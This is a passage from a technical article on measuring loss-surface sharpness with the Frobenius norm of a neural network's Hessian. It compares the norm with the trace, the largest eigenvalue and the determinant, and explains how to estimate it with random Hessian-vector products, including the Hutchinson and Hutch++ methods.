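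In an example with two inputs and two outputs, suppose the second matrix has squared singular values 1 and 1. If the first matrix has squared singular values 2 and 2, the Hessian has four eigenvalues of 3, with trace 12 and F = 6. If they are 4 and 0 instead, the eigenvalues are 5, 5, 1 and 1. The trace is still 12, because it depends only on the sum of the squared weights in each layer, but F rises to 7.2, because it also depends on how far a layer concentrates its weight in a few directions.

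### Negative eigenvalues

Tahmasebi and colleagues use the loss ½(x₁² − x₂²) as an example of what the trace can miss. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the trace is zero everywhere, as it would be for a flat surface. A random step leaves the loss unchanged on average because rises in one direction cancel falls in the other. The Frobenius norm F squares the eigenvalues, which removes their signs, so F = √2. If the eigenvalues were 100 and −100, the trace would still be zero, but F would be about 141.

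F is zero only if every eigenvalue is zero, which is why Tahmasebi and colleagues consider it a natural measure of sharpness for non-convex losses. But it does not distinguish a saddle from a bowl. F is √2 both for a saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1 and for a bowl with eigenvalues 1 and 1. The trace is more informative here, because it is 0 for the saddle and 2 for the bowl.

How much this matters depends on where training stopped. In the small networks that Sagun and colleagues trained for a very long time, the negative eigenvalues were tiny compared with the large positive ones, so they would hardly change the trace. But a broad band of eigenvalues around zero can cancel out in the trace and still add substantially to F². If half a million eigenvalues are 0.01 and another half a million are −0.01, they add nothing to the trace but contribute 100 to F², as much as a single eigenvalue of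 10.

### How far apart the summaries can be

Let M be the largest absolute eigenvalue and let r be the rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. F² is a sum of r positive terms, the largest of which is M². The sum is at least M² and at most rM², so

M ≤ F ≤ √r × M.

The Frobenius norm F equals the largest absolute eigenvalue M when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, and √r × M when all r non-zero eigenvalues have the same absolute value. For VGG-16, Granziol's upper limit on the rank r was 577,600, whose square root is 760. The norm could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 760 times M, so neither determines the other.

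The square of the trace equals F² plus twice the sum of the products λᵢλⱼ, one for each pair of eigenvalues. If no eigenvalue is negative, none of these products is negative, so F is at most the trace. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the trace is at most √r × F. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) states both results, using the number of parameters in place of r. In the two-parameter example, M = 3.618, F = 3.873 and the trace is 5.

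F lies between the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the trace, and it tends to be closer to λ₁. Since λᵢ² ≤ λ₁λᵢ for every i, F² is at most λ₁ times the trace, so F is at most the geometric mean of λ₁ and the trace.

An invented spectrum with the usual shape might have ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001. The trace is 1,100, of which the million small eigenvalues supply 1,000. F² is 1,001, of which they supply 1. In this example the trace mostly measures the small eigenvalues, while F almost entirely measures the ten large ones. Unlike λ₁, F also depends on how many large eigenvalues there are. If there were only one eigenvalue of 10, λ₁ would stay the same but F would fall from 31.6 to 10.0.

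### The determinant and the norm

If all the eigenvalues are positive, we can turn each of the four summaries into an average eigenvalue. The p-th root of the determinant is the geometric mean, the trace divided by p is the ordinary mean, and F/√p is the root mean square. The largest eigenvalue is an average that puts all its weight on the top of the spectrum. These averages never decrease in the order given, and for the two-parameter example they are 2.24, 2.50, 2.74 and 3.62.

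The comparison between determinant and norm follows from the inequality between geometric and ordinary means, applied to the squared eigenvalues. The p-th root of their product is at most their average, F²/p. Taking square roots gives

|det H|^(1/p) ≤ F/√p.

This holds whatever the signs of the eigenvalues. If they are all positive, a small norm implies a small determinant, so the ellipsoid of low loss is large. In the two-parameter example with T = 0.01, the norm implies an area of at least 0.023, and the true area is 0.028.

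But the inequality gives only a lower bound on the volume. A minimum with a large norm can have any volume above that bound, because shrinking one small eigenvalue towards zero makes the volume grow without limit while F barely changes. The summaries can therefore rank two minima in opposite orders, as they do for both pairs in this table.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Largest | F | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
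| 3 and 0.01 | 3.01 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| One of 10, 999 of zero | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A thousand of 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

In the first pair, the minimum with eigenvalues 3 and 0.01 is sharper by the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm, but its low-loss region has 5.8 times the area of the other minimum's. With T = 0.01, the region is an ellipse that extends 0.08 from the minimum in the steep direction and 1.41 in the shallow one, while the other minimum's region is a circle of radius 0.14. The extra area comes entirely from the long axis, so the comparison is valid only if the quadratic approximation still holds at a distance of 1.41.

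In the second pair, the trace and the norm give opposite rankings. A random step with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 on average at the minimum with the single eigenvalue of 10, and by 0.5 at the one with a thousand small eigenvalues, so the second minimum is ten times as sharp by the trace. But the mean squared gradient after the step, which depends on the norm, is 1 at the first and 0.1 at the second. The second minimum is also sharper by the determinant, which is zero at the first because the quadratic loss there does not rise in 999 directions.

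### The objection that the norm does not track volume

As a measure of volume, even the trace gives too little weight to small eigenvalues. *Hessian and Basin volume* calls the trace "simply the wrong measure" and probably a rather poor proxy for the determinant. The post also criticises the sharpness measure of Keskar and colleagues because it gives large eigenvalues more influence than the trace does, when a correction should give them less.

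The same criticism applies to the Frobenius norm. Doubling any eigenvalue adds log 2 to the log-determinant. But doubling an eigenvalue of 10 raises the trace by 10,000 times as much as doubling one of 0.001, and raises F² by 100 million times as much.

The order of the averages leads to the same conclusion, because when the eigenvalues are positive, the root mean square is at least as far from the geometric mean as the ordinary mean is. In the earlier network with 500 eigenvalues of 1 and 500 of 0.01, replacing the geometric mean with the ordinary mean made the volume too small by a factor of about 10³⁵¹. The factor is about 10⁴²⁵ with the root mean square and 10⁵⁰⁰ with the largest eigenvalue.

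This weakens one inference that Wu and colleagues draw. They conclude from their plots, which use the norm for the larger network, that bad minima can have exponentially less volume than good ones. A larger norm at the bad minima only lowers the guaranteed minimum volume, so it does not establish this. The conclusion would follow if the two spectra had the same shape and differed only in scale. Doubling all of 500,000 eigenvalues, for example, would double F and shrink the volume by a factor of about 10⁷⁵²⁵⁷. But F depends so little on the small eigenvalues that we cannot tell from it whether they have doubled too. Wu and colleagues call a Hessian-based characterisation of the volume a rough estimate.

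The small eigenvalues are arguably too poorly determined to be worth including. As explained earlier, rounding errors in a million tiny eigenvalues can make the log-determinant uncertain by millions. If those eigenvalues are no larger than 10⁻⁶, they add at most 0.000001 to F². F is stable because small eigenvalues barely affect it, which is also why it is a poor guide to volume.

This is a good reason to distrust a computed determinant, but the norm still does not measure volume. The reason also applies only to eigenvalues close to the limit of precision. An eigenvalue of 0.01, like the one in the first pair above, is usually large enough to measure, but it has almost no effect on F.

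The dispute is over which quantity to measure. The trace, the Frobenius norm and the largest eigenvalue measure how the loss changes for a step of a given size, while the determinant measures the volume of the region in which the loss rises by no more than a given amount. Nearly flat directions hardly affect the change in loss, which is the sense in which Zhang, Sun and Liu say that near-zero eigenvalues play a minor role, but these directions affect the volume most.

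Wu and colleagues also give an argument for the norm that does not rely on volume. For a network with one hidden layer, they measure complexity by the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. Twice this quantity is at most ‖B‖⁴ + G², where ‖B‖ is the Frobenius norm of the first layer's weights and G is the Frobenius norm of the Fisher information matrix for the hidden layer's biases, the constants added to each unit's input. With enough data and a small training error, this matrix is close to the corresponding block of the Hessian, up to a constant factor. If the first layer's weights are also small, a small Hessian norm therefore limits how steeply the output changes with the input. However, a small trace would give the same guarantee, because the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues and its trace is therefore at least G.

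### The case for the largest eigenvalue

Omae and colleagues regard the trace as a valid indicator of sharpness when the Hessian is positive definite, but they prefer the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and describe minimising it as "more pivotal" for generalisation. One reason is that, at a true minimum, the loss is flat in every direction if λ₁ is close to zero. A small trace would guarantee this too, but it is a much stricter condition, because millions of small eigenvalues can add up to a large trace.

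The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, also arises in work on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that tries to reduce the highest loss within a small ball around the parameters. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) shows that penalising λ₁ amounts to penalising an upper bound on this objective. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that SAM's steps do not align well with the top eigenvector in realistic settings, and proposes estimating that eigenvector directly.

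For the geometry, the choice of measure depends on the kind of disturbance. Independent errors in all the weights, such as rounding, behave like the random step, so the trace and the norm describe their effect. The largest eigenvalue describes a disturbance in the worst direction. The experiments of Omae and colleagues do not show whether the largest eigenvalue is also a better guide to generalisation than the trace or the norm, because they do not compare it with either.

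In fact, their main result leads back to the Frobenius norm. They have no formula for λ₁ itself, so they use an upper bound that Wolkowicz and Styan published in 1980:

λ₁ ≤ μ + √(p − 1) × s,

where μ and s are again the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. To see why it holds, let d = λ₁ − μ. The deviations of all the eigenvalues from the mean sum to zero, so the other p − 1 deviations sum to −d, and their squares sum to at least d²/(p − 1). Adding d² itself gives ps² ≥ d²p/(p − 1), which rearranges to the bound. The trace and F² are enough to compute both μ and s.

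This bound never exceeds F, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and in a large network the two are often almost equal. For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, both are about 31.6, more than three times the true λ₁. The bound is exact when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, and it was close to λ₁ in the experiments of Omae and colleagues, but most of those networks had only 13 parameters. Using the bound to control the largest eigenvalue in a large network in effect controls the Frobenius norm. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, derives the direction in parameter space that lowers the bound fastest and explains it as a combination of lowering the mean of the eigenvalues and narrowing their spread.

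Omae and colleagues give a caution that applies to all these measures. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the bound falls to zero as the network's predicted probabilities approach the training labels, and so do their formulas for the trace and the norm. An extremely overfitted network would therefore look perfectly flat, even if it performed badly on new data.

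## How can the Frobenius norm be estimated without writing the Hessian down?

If the parameters move from a minimum by a small random step σv, the mean squared length of the new gradient is about σ²F². We can therefore estimate F by taking random steps and measuring gradients, without knowing any entry of H. A more exact version computes Hv directly, without moving the parameters.

### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

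A training program computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's operations and applies the chain rule to each. Backpropagation can differentiate any single number that depends smoothly on the parameters, and it takes only a few times as long as computing the number itself. The loss is one such number. Another is the dot product of the gradient g with a fixed vector v,

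g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₚvₚ.

The derivative of g·v with respect to θᵢ is the sum of vⱼ ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ over all j. Since gⱼ is ∂L/∂θⱼ, each ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ is the Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ, and the sum is entry i of Hv. A second backpropagation, through g·v, therefore gives the whole vector Hv, exact up to rounding.

In the two-parameter example, the gradient at a displacement (a, b) from the minimum is (3a + b, a + 2b). For v = (1, 1), the dot product of the gradient and v is 4a + 3b, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are 4 and 3. Multiplying the Hessian [[3, 1], [1, 2]] by v also gives (4, 3).

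Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, computed the same vector differently. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves along v, so he differentiated every equation of backpropagation in that direction and ran the new equations alongside the old ones. Time and memory grow in proportion to p, while multiplying a stored Hessian by a vector takes about p² operations. Pearlmutter notes that Werbos had already derived the algorithm in 1988 by differentiating g·v, and that Møller found it independently.

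ICLR Blogposts published a benchmark of three ways to order the two differentiations in a Hessian-vector product, using a ResNet image classifier, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. Overall, one product took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times as much memory. The software mattered at least as much as the order. With compiled code in JAX, a Python library, all three orders took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, the factor was four to five for the vision transformer and BERT.

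For the 7-billion-parameter model considered earlier, v and Hv occupy 28 gigabytes each, against almost 200 exabytes for the Hessian.

### The finite-difference version

One can also approximate Hv from two ordinary gradients, with no second differentiation. For a small number ε, Taylor's theorem gives

∇L(θ ± εv) ≈ g ± εHv + ½ε²c₂ ± ⅙ε³c₃,

where c₂ and c₃ are vectors that depend on v and on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes g and c₂, which leaves

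[∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε ≈ Hv + ⅙ε²c₃.

The last term is the truncation error, which shrinks in proportion to ε². Pearlmutter describes a one-sided version, [∇L(θ + εv) − g]/ε, which saves a gradient evaluation if g is already known. But c₂ no longer cancels, so the error shrinks only in proportion to ε. For the one-parameter loss e^θ at θ = 0, where the second derivative is 1, the one-sided formula with ε = 0.1 gives 1.052 and the two-sided one gives 1.0017.

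Making ε too small makes the result less accurate. Pearlmutter points out that adding a tiny εv to much larger weights loses precision, and so does subtracting two nearly identical gradients. Dividing by 2ε then magnifies the rounding errors. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic with ε = 10⁻⁷, the two-sided formula gives 1.19 for the derivative of e^θ at θ = 0, where the correct value is 1.

The best ε balances the two kinds of error, and it is roughly the cube root of the relative precision of the arithmetic. hessian-eigenthings' *Numerical stability*, a page from the documentation of a PyTorch library for Hessian calculations, gives these values:

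| Number format | Best ε | Realistic relative error in Hv |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 32-bit | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.1 | 1% to 5% |

These are rules of thumb. Granziol and Juarev derive a similar range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit arithmetic, but somewhat smaller values worked better in their tests on a language model with 160 million parameters. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the spectrum had clear isolated large eigenvalues, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² it looked like that of a random matrix.

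Their values of ε assume that v has length one, so ε is the length of the whole step. A vector of p random signs has length √p, so the same ε produces a step √p times as long. Stan's *Automatic Differentiation* library, written for statistical modelling, avoids this by dividing ε by the length of v.

In a large network, a step of reasonable total length may be too small to change the individual weights. If a step of length 0.1 is spread over a billion parameters, each one moves by about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A bfloat16 weight near 0.05 can only change in increments of about 0.00024, so it would not move. The weights must therefore be stored in a more precise format, even if other parts of the calculation do not need one.

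Despite these errors, finite differences are useful for models too large for one processor. PyTorch's standard method for splitting such models, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, disrupts the record of operations needed for a second backpropagation, as hessian-eigenthings' *Why HVP, not full H* explains. The method still computes ordinary gradients correctly, which are all the two-sided formula needs. Granziol and Juarev used this formula for their large language models.

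### Networks with kinks

Many networks use the ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no second derivative there. Granziol and Juarev's error formula assumes that the loss has four continuous derivatives, which is not true of a ReLU network's loss.

In a ReLU network, the exact Hessian-vector product reflects only the curvature of the smooth piece of the loss surface that contains θ, and leaves out the kinks between pieces. Pearlmutter's equations include the second derivative of each unit's activation function, which for a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink.

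A finite difference, by contrast, includes the jump in the gradient at every kink between its two evaluation points. Suppose a loss is ½θ², plus 0.01(θ − 0.001) when θ is above 0.001. The second derivative at θ = 0 is 1, and the two-sided formula gives 1 with ε = 0.0005. With ε = 0.002, the right-hand gradient includes the extra 0.01, so the formula gives 3.5. With ε = 0.1, the same jump is divided by a longer interval, so the formula gives 1.05.

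In a real network, almost every step crosses some kinks, because each unit can switch on or off separately for each training example. If a network had 300,000 ReLUs, and moving from one evaluation point to the other changed a typical unit's input by 0.01% of its usual range, about 30 units would switch for each training image.

These switches may still have little effect at a good minimum. When a unit switches for training example i, the gradient jumps by an amount proportional to the output derivative ℓ′ᵢ, which is close to zero if the network fits the example well. Where the fit is poor, the two methods can differ noticeably because they measure different quantities. The exact product gives the curvature at a point, while the finite difference gives the average curvature along a short line, including any kinks. Granziol and Juarev describe finite differences as a local averaging that suppresses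 fine ripples in the loss.

### From products to the norm

Let v be a probe vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry i of Hv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvⱼ over j, and its square is

(Hv)ᵢ² = Σⱼ Σₖ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ vⱼ vₖ.

Now average over the random choice of v. If j and k differ, vⱼvₖ averages to zero, because the two entries are independent and each has mean 0. If j = k, the product is vⱼ², which averages to 1. Only the terms with j = k survive:

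E[(Hv)ᵢ²] = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ².

This is the sum of the squared entries in row i. Adding up all the rows gives

E[|Hv|²] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = trace(H²) = F².

The same reasoning gives the trace. The number vᵀHv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j, and on average only the diagonal terms remain:

E[vᵀHv] = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = trace(H).

Once a program has computed Hv for a random probe v, it can estimate the squared Frobenius norm by taking the dot product of Hv with itself, and the trace, with almost no extra work, by taking the dot product of Hv with v. Neither estimate depends on the signs of the eigenvalues, so both remain valid at a saddle point. Because H is symmetric, vᵀH²v equals |Hv|², so the norm needs only one product with H per probe, whereas the log-determinant needs more than one.

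Computing H column by column and adding up the squared lengths of the columns gives F² with no randomness, but it takes p products. A smaller fixed set of probes can give a badly wrong answer. In the two-parameter example, always using (1, −1) gives 5 for the squared norm, whose true value is 15. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that for any such set there is a matrix whose important directions are nearly orthogonal to the probes. Random probes avoid this because they don't exclude any direction in advance.

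### The procedure

The steps below estimate the norm and the trace together from M probe vectors.

1. Choose the parameters θ, the data set and M.
2. Draw a vector v with p entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Standard normal entries also work.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss, keeping the record of operations that produced it.
4. Form the number g·v and differentiate it with respect to the parameters. The result is h = Hv. If the data set is too large to process at once, do this for one batch at a time and average the resulting vectors, weighted by batch size.
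5. Compute |h|² and v·h, and add each to its running total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh random vectors until there have been M products.
7. Divide both totals by M. The first average estimates F² and the second estimates the trace. Take the square root of the first to estimate F.

In step 4, the averaging over batches must come before the squaring, because the squared length of an average is not the average of the squared lengths. Using only some of the batches introduces a separate error.

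For H = [[3, 1], [1, 2]], only two sign vectors matter, because v and −v give the same results.

| Probe v | Hv | Squared length of Hv | vᵀHv |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 25 | 7 |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 5 | 3 |
| Average | | 15 | 5 |

The averages equal the squared norm and the trace exactly because the table contains every possible probe. For a large network, a practical calculation uses only a tiny random sample of the 2^p sign vectors, so its result varies from run to run.

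### From Girard and Hutchinson to the 2017 formula

The estimator predates its use on neural networks. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) traces it to Girard, who in 1987 drew his vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √p. The derivation requires only that a vector's entries be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Girard's entries meet this condition, although they are dependent because their squares must add up to p. Hutchinson proposed random signs shortly afterwards. According to *Estimating the Trace of an Implicit Matrix* (2011), the physicists Silver and Röder used normally distributed entries in 1997.

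Many authors credit Hutchinson alone for the estimator. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) calls the history "somewhat murky" and notes that the abstract of Hutchinson's own paper cites Girard. It also finds closely related expressions in quantum physics from the late 1920s. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) uses the name Girard–Hutchinson estimator because Girard used the method and Hutchinson popularized it.

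Skilling also introduced this random-vector estimate of a trace in 1989, as *Estimating the Spectral Density* (2018) notes, and used it to recover the whole distribution of a matrix's eigenvalues. Pearlmutter describes the method as drawing a random vector v₀, computing v₁ = Hv₀, v₂ = Hv₁ and so on, and taking dot products between these vectors. Each dot product estimates the sum of some power of the eigenvalues. The product v₀·v₁ estimates the trace, and v₁·v₁ estimates the squared Frobenius norm. Pearlmutter pointed out that his exact Hessian-vector products made the method usable for neural networks, so all the parts of the procedure above were in print by 1993.

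Wu and colleagues combined normally distributed probes with finite differences in 2017. Their formula is

F² ≈ (1 / 4Mε²) Σᵢ |∇L(θ + εvᵢ) − ∇L(θ − εvᵢ)|²,

where the sum runs over M probe vectors. The factor 4ε² comes from squaring the 2ε in the finite difference. They used M = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵ on their half-million-parameter network, the image classifier ResNet-32, which they had trained on 10,000 photographs. One estimate requires 200 gradients over the data set. Computing every column of the Hessian by the same method would require a million.

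Their ε is far below the recommended values for 32-bit arithmetic, but those values assume probes of length one. Their probes have 500,000 standard normal entries, so each has length close to √500,000, or about 707, and each step has length about 0.007. This is within the theoretical range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² but longer than the steps that worked best in Granziol and Juarev's tests, so truncation is, if anything, a greater concern here than rounding. Those tests used a different kind of network, so they do not show that the step was too long. Repeating the estimate with ε halved would check this directly.

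Wu and colleagues used ReLUs in all their experiments, so the kinks in these functions also contribute to their estimates. The networks they compared had about 100% accuracy on the training images, which should have kept the jumps in the gradient small.

Squaring also makes the norm estimate more sensitive than the trace estimate to errors in the products. Suppose a program returns Hv + e, where e is an error unrelated to Hv. The squared length is then too large by |e|² on average, and more probes do not remove the excess. The trace estimate averages vᵀHv, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

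For a given F, this error matters more in larger networks, because Hv typically has length about F/√p when v is a random vector of length one. For the earlier spectrum, with F = 31.6 and about a million parameters, that length is about 0.032. Granziol and Juarev's typical 32-bit error of 10⁻⁵ is negligible in comparison, but their bfloat16 figure of 10⁻² would inflate F² by about 10%. With a billion parameters and the same F, Hv would have length about 0.001, and the bfloat16 estimate of F² would be about a hundred times too large.

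### The bias from taking a square root

With exact products, the estimate of F² is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible probes is the true value. The square root of the estimate is, on average, slightly lower than F. The square root curve flattens as it rises, so an overestimate of F² raises the root by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

A single sign vector shows the effect in the two-parameter example. The estimate of F² is 25 or 5, with equal probability, so the estimate of F is 5 or 2.236. These average 3.618, which is 6.6% below the true 3.873. (The average happens to equal the largest eigenvalue, but only by coincidence.)

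More generally, the estimate of F² can be written as F²(1 + x), where the relative error x has mean 0 and variance c². For small x, √(1 + x) is approximately 1 + x/2 − x²/8. The x/2 term averages to zero, so the mean estimate of F is about F(1 − c²/8). With M normally distributed probes, c² is at most 2/M. For the 100 probes used by Wu and colleagues, the bias is at most about 0.25%, while the random error in a single estimate of F could be about 7%.

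The bias becomes important only if someone averages |Hv| over many probes instead of averaging |Hv|² and then taking one square root. Averaging |Hv| leaves the whole single-probe bias in place, so in the example the estimate would converge to 3.618 rather than the true norm as more probes were added.

### Software

curvlinops, a PyTorch library, has a function for exactly this estimate, `hutchinson_squared_fro`. It accepts any matrix that PyTorch can multiply by a vector, including a Hessian that the program never forms. It uses sign vectors unless the user asks for normal ones, and it returns F², so the user has to take the square root. The function refuses to run if the number of products is at least the smaller dimension of the matrix, because the exact answer would then take no more work.

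The example in its documentation uses a random 40-by-40 matrix whose squared Frobenius norm is 530.9. The estimate is 156.7 with one probe and 628.9 with thirty. After taking square roots, the true norm is 23.0 and the estimates are 12.5 and 25.1.

hessian-eigenthings computes the trace, the largest eigenvalues and the overall distribution of eigenvalues. It offers both exact and finite-difference products, with exact ones as the default, and chooses ε according to the number format. To obtain the Frobenius norm, a user can take the products it returns, average their squared lengths and take the square root. In plain PyTorch, the exact product itself takes three lines: one for the gradient, one for its dot product with v, and one to differentiate the result.

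## How many random vectors does a reliable estimate need?

With a hundred probe vectors, the typical error in the Frobenius norm F is at most about 7%, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many vectors. The error is largest when only one or two of the Hessian's eigenvalues contribute much to F, which is close to the usual situation in trained networks. Newer methods are more accurate for the same number of Hessian-vector products.

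### The variance of the simple estimate

Let r be the number of probe vectors, and let their entries be standard normal, or Gaussian. If z₁, …, zₚ are the components of a probe v along the eigenvectors of H, then

|Hv|² = λ₁²z₁² + λ₂²z₂² + … + λₚ²zₚ².

Each zᵢ² has variance 2 and the terms are independent, so the variance of |Hv|² is twice the sum of the λᵢ⁴. Averaging over r independent probes divides this by r:

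variance of the estimate of F² = (2/r)(λ₁⁴ + λ₂⁴ + … + λₚ⁴).

To compare networks, we need the error as a share of the true value. Define the effective rank as

R = F⁴ / (λ₁⁴ + λ₂⁴ + … + λₚ⁴).

Dividing the standard deviation by F² then gives

relative error of F² = √(2/(rR)).

The effective rank is k if k eigenvalues have the same non-zero absolute value and the rest are zero. It never exceeds the ordinary rank. For eigenvalues of 10, 9, 8, ..., 1, it is 5.9. For the earlier spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, it is 10.0, because the million small ones add almost nothing to either sum.

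With r = 100, the relative error of F² is about 14% for R = 1 and 4.5% for R = 10, and that of F is about half as large. The table gives the number of probes needed to reach a given error in F².

| Relative error of F² | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 5% | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

Granziol and Juarev measured 22 seconds per Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 products take about 37 minutes and 20,000 take about five days.

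The estimate is noisy when a few eigenvalues dominate, because it depends on how closely each probe lines up with their eigenvectors. Suppose only λ₁ is non-zero. A probe then gives λ₁²z₁², where z₁ is its component along the first eigenvector, and z₁² is often close to 0 and sometimes above 4. If half a million eigenvalues are equal instead, a single probe averages half a million squared draws, and its relative error is 0.2%. Trained networks are usually much closer to the first case.

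### The risk of a bad estimate

How often an estimate is badly wrong depends on its whole distribution, not just its standard deviation. If one eigenvalue dominates, the estimate of F² is F² times the average of the squares of r independent standard normal draws. This average is a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom, divided by r. In that case, 90% of the estimates of F lie between 0.88 and 1.12 times the true value with 100 probes, between 0.63 and 1.35 times with 10 probes, and between 0.06 and 1.96 times with a single probe.

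Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner (2022) prove in *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* that the estimate is most likely to fall below any given fraction of F² when the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue. So with 10 Gaussian probes, the chance of getting an estimate of F below 0.63F is at most 5% for any network.

The risk falls quickly as the curvature is spread over more eigenvalues. *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* (Bujanović and Kressner, 2020) quotes a bound of exp(−rρε²/4) on the probability that the estimate is below (1 − ε)F². Here r is the number of probes and ρ is the stable rank, another way of counting the eigenvalues that matter, which also equals k when there are k equal eigenvalues. With 100 probes and ε = 0.2, the bound is 37% for one eigenvalue and 0.005% for ten equal ones. The bound is cautious, since the true probability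 for one eigenvalue is about 7%.

In practice R is not known beforehand, but a program can compute an error bar from the probes by dividing the standard deviation of the r values of |Hv|² by √r. With only a few probes this error bar is unreliable, because the sample may miss the rare probes that line up with the top eigenvector.

### The trace and sign vectors

The corresponding formula for the trace, which Persson and colleagues also use, is

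variance of the estimate of the trace = (2/r)F².

With r probes, the relative error of the trace estimate is √(2/r) × F/|trace|. For the spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, 100 probes give the trace to within about 0.4%, against 4.5% for F², because the million small eigenvalues contribute most of the trace but hardly any of the noise. But when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, its relative error has no upper limit, while the relative error of F² never exceeds √(2/r).

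Sign vectors give an estimate with a smaller variance than Gaussian vectors do. With sign vectors, every vᵢ² equals 1, so the diagonal entries of H² add the same amount to every estimate, and only the off-diagonal entries cause noise. The variance is 2/r times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of H², whereas for Gaussian vectors it is 2/r times the sum of all the squared entries. In the two-parameter example, H² = [[10, 5], [5, 5]], so the variance with one random vector is 100 for a sign vector and 350 for a Gaussian one.

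In a large network the advantage may be tiny. If the dominant eigenvector is spread evenly over a million parameters, the diagonal accounts for only a millionth of the sum. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2021) say in *Hutch++* that both choices perform similarly.

Sign vectors can also give an estimate of exactly zero for a nonzero Hessian. For H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], where F² = 4, the probe (1, 1) gives 8 and the probe (1, −1) gives 0, so five random sign vectors have a 1 in 32 chance of all giving zero. A Gaussian probe can give a value close to zero if it is nearly orthogonal to the only curved direction, but it gives exactly zero with probability zero.

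### Hutch++: computing the dominant part exactly

The large eigenvalues cause most of the noise, so Hutch++, a method by Meyer and colleagues, computes their contribution directly and uses random probes only for the remainder. It estimates the trace of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. H² has none, even when H does, and the trace of H² is F².

For a symmetric H, the version that needs the fewest products is Nyström++, a variant due to Persson and colleagues. It runs as follows.

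1. Draw k random vectors and multiply each by H. This stretches them most along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the products lean towards those directions.
2. Replace the k products by unit vectors q₁, …, qₖ that are at right angles and span the same space. Multiply each qᵢ by H and add up the squared lengths |Hqᵢ|². This sum is the exact contribution of these directions to F².
3. Draw k fresh probes, multiply each by H, and subtract the components of the result along q₁, …, qₖ. The average squared length of what is left estimates the rest of F².
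4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3.

The method takes 3k products with H. Hutch++ itself takes 4k when applied efficiently to H², because it multiplies the vectors in step 1 by H twice.

Meyer and colleagues explain the gain with a short calculation. Suppose that q₁, …, qₖ are exactly the eigenvectors with the k largest squared eigenvalues. Those squares add up to at most F², so the next largest squared eigenvalue is at most F²/k. The fourth powers of the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most (F²/k) × F², or F⁴/k. With k probes, the variance is at most (2/k)(F⁴/k), and the relative error is at most √2/k.

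The error is now proportional to 1/k instead of 1/√k, so reaching a relative error ε takes on the order of 1/ε products, whereas the simple estimate can need on the order of 1/ε². With exact eigenvectors, k = 142 is enough for an error of 1%. That takes 426 products, compared with as many as 20,000 for the simple estimate. Step 1 finds the eigenvectors only approximately, but Meyer and colleagues prove that this increases the number of products needed by at most a constant factor.

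Dividing the products equally between the steps can waste some of them. If a few eigenvalues account for nearly all of F², the random probes in step 3 have little left to estimate, and if all the eigenvalues are similar, finding the top ones helps little. Persson and colleagues therefore also developed a version that chooses k as it runs, to reach a given error with as few products as possible. In one of their examples, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the best k for an error of 5% of the trace was 7.

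*XTrace* (2023) builds a low-rank approximation from all the random vectors except one, uses the vector it left out to estimate the remainder, and repeats this for each vector in turn, so it doesn't need to divide the vectors into two groups. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread gives an error estimate without any extra matrix-vector products. *Make the most of what you have* calls this the leave-one-out approach and extends it to other quantities, such as the diagonal of a matrix.

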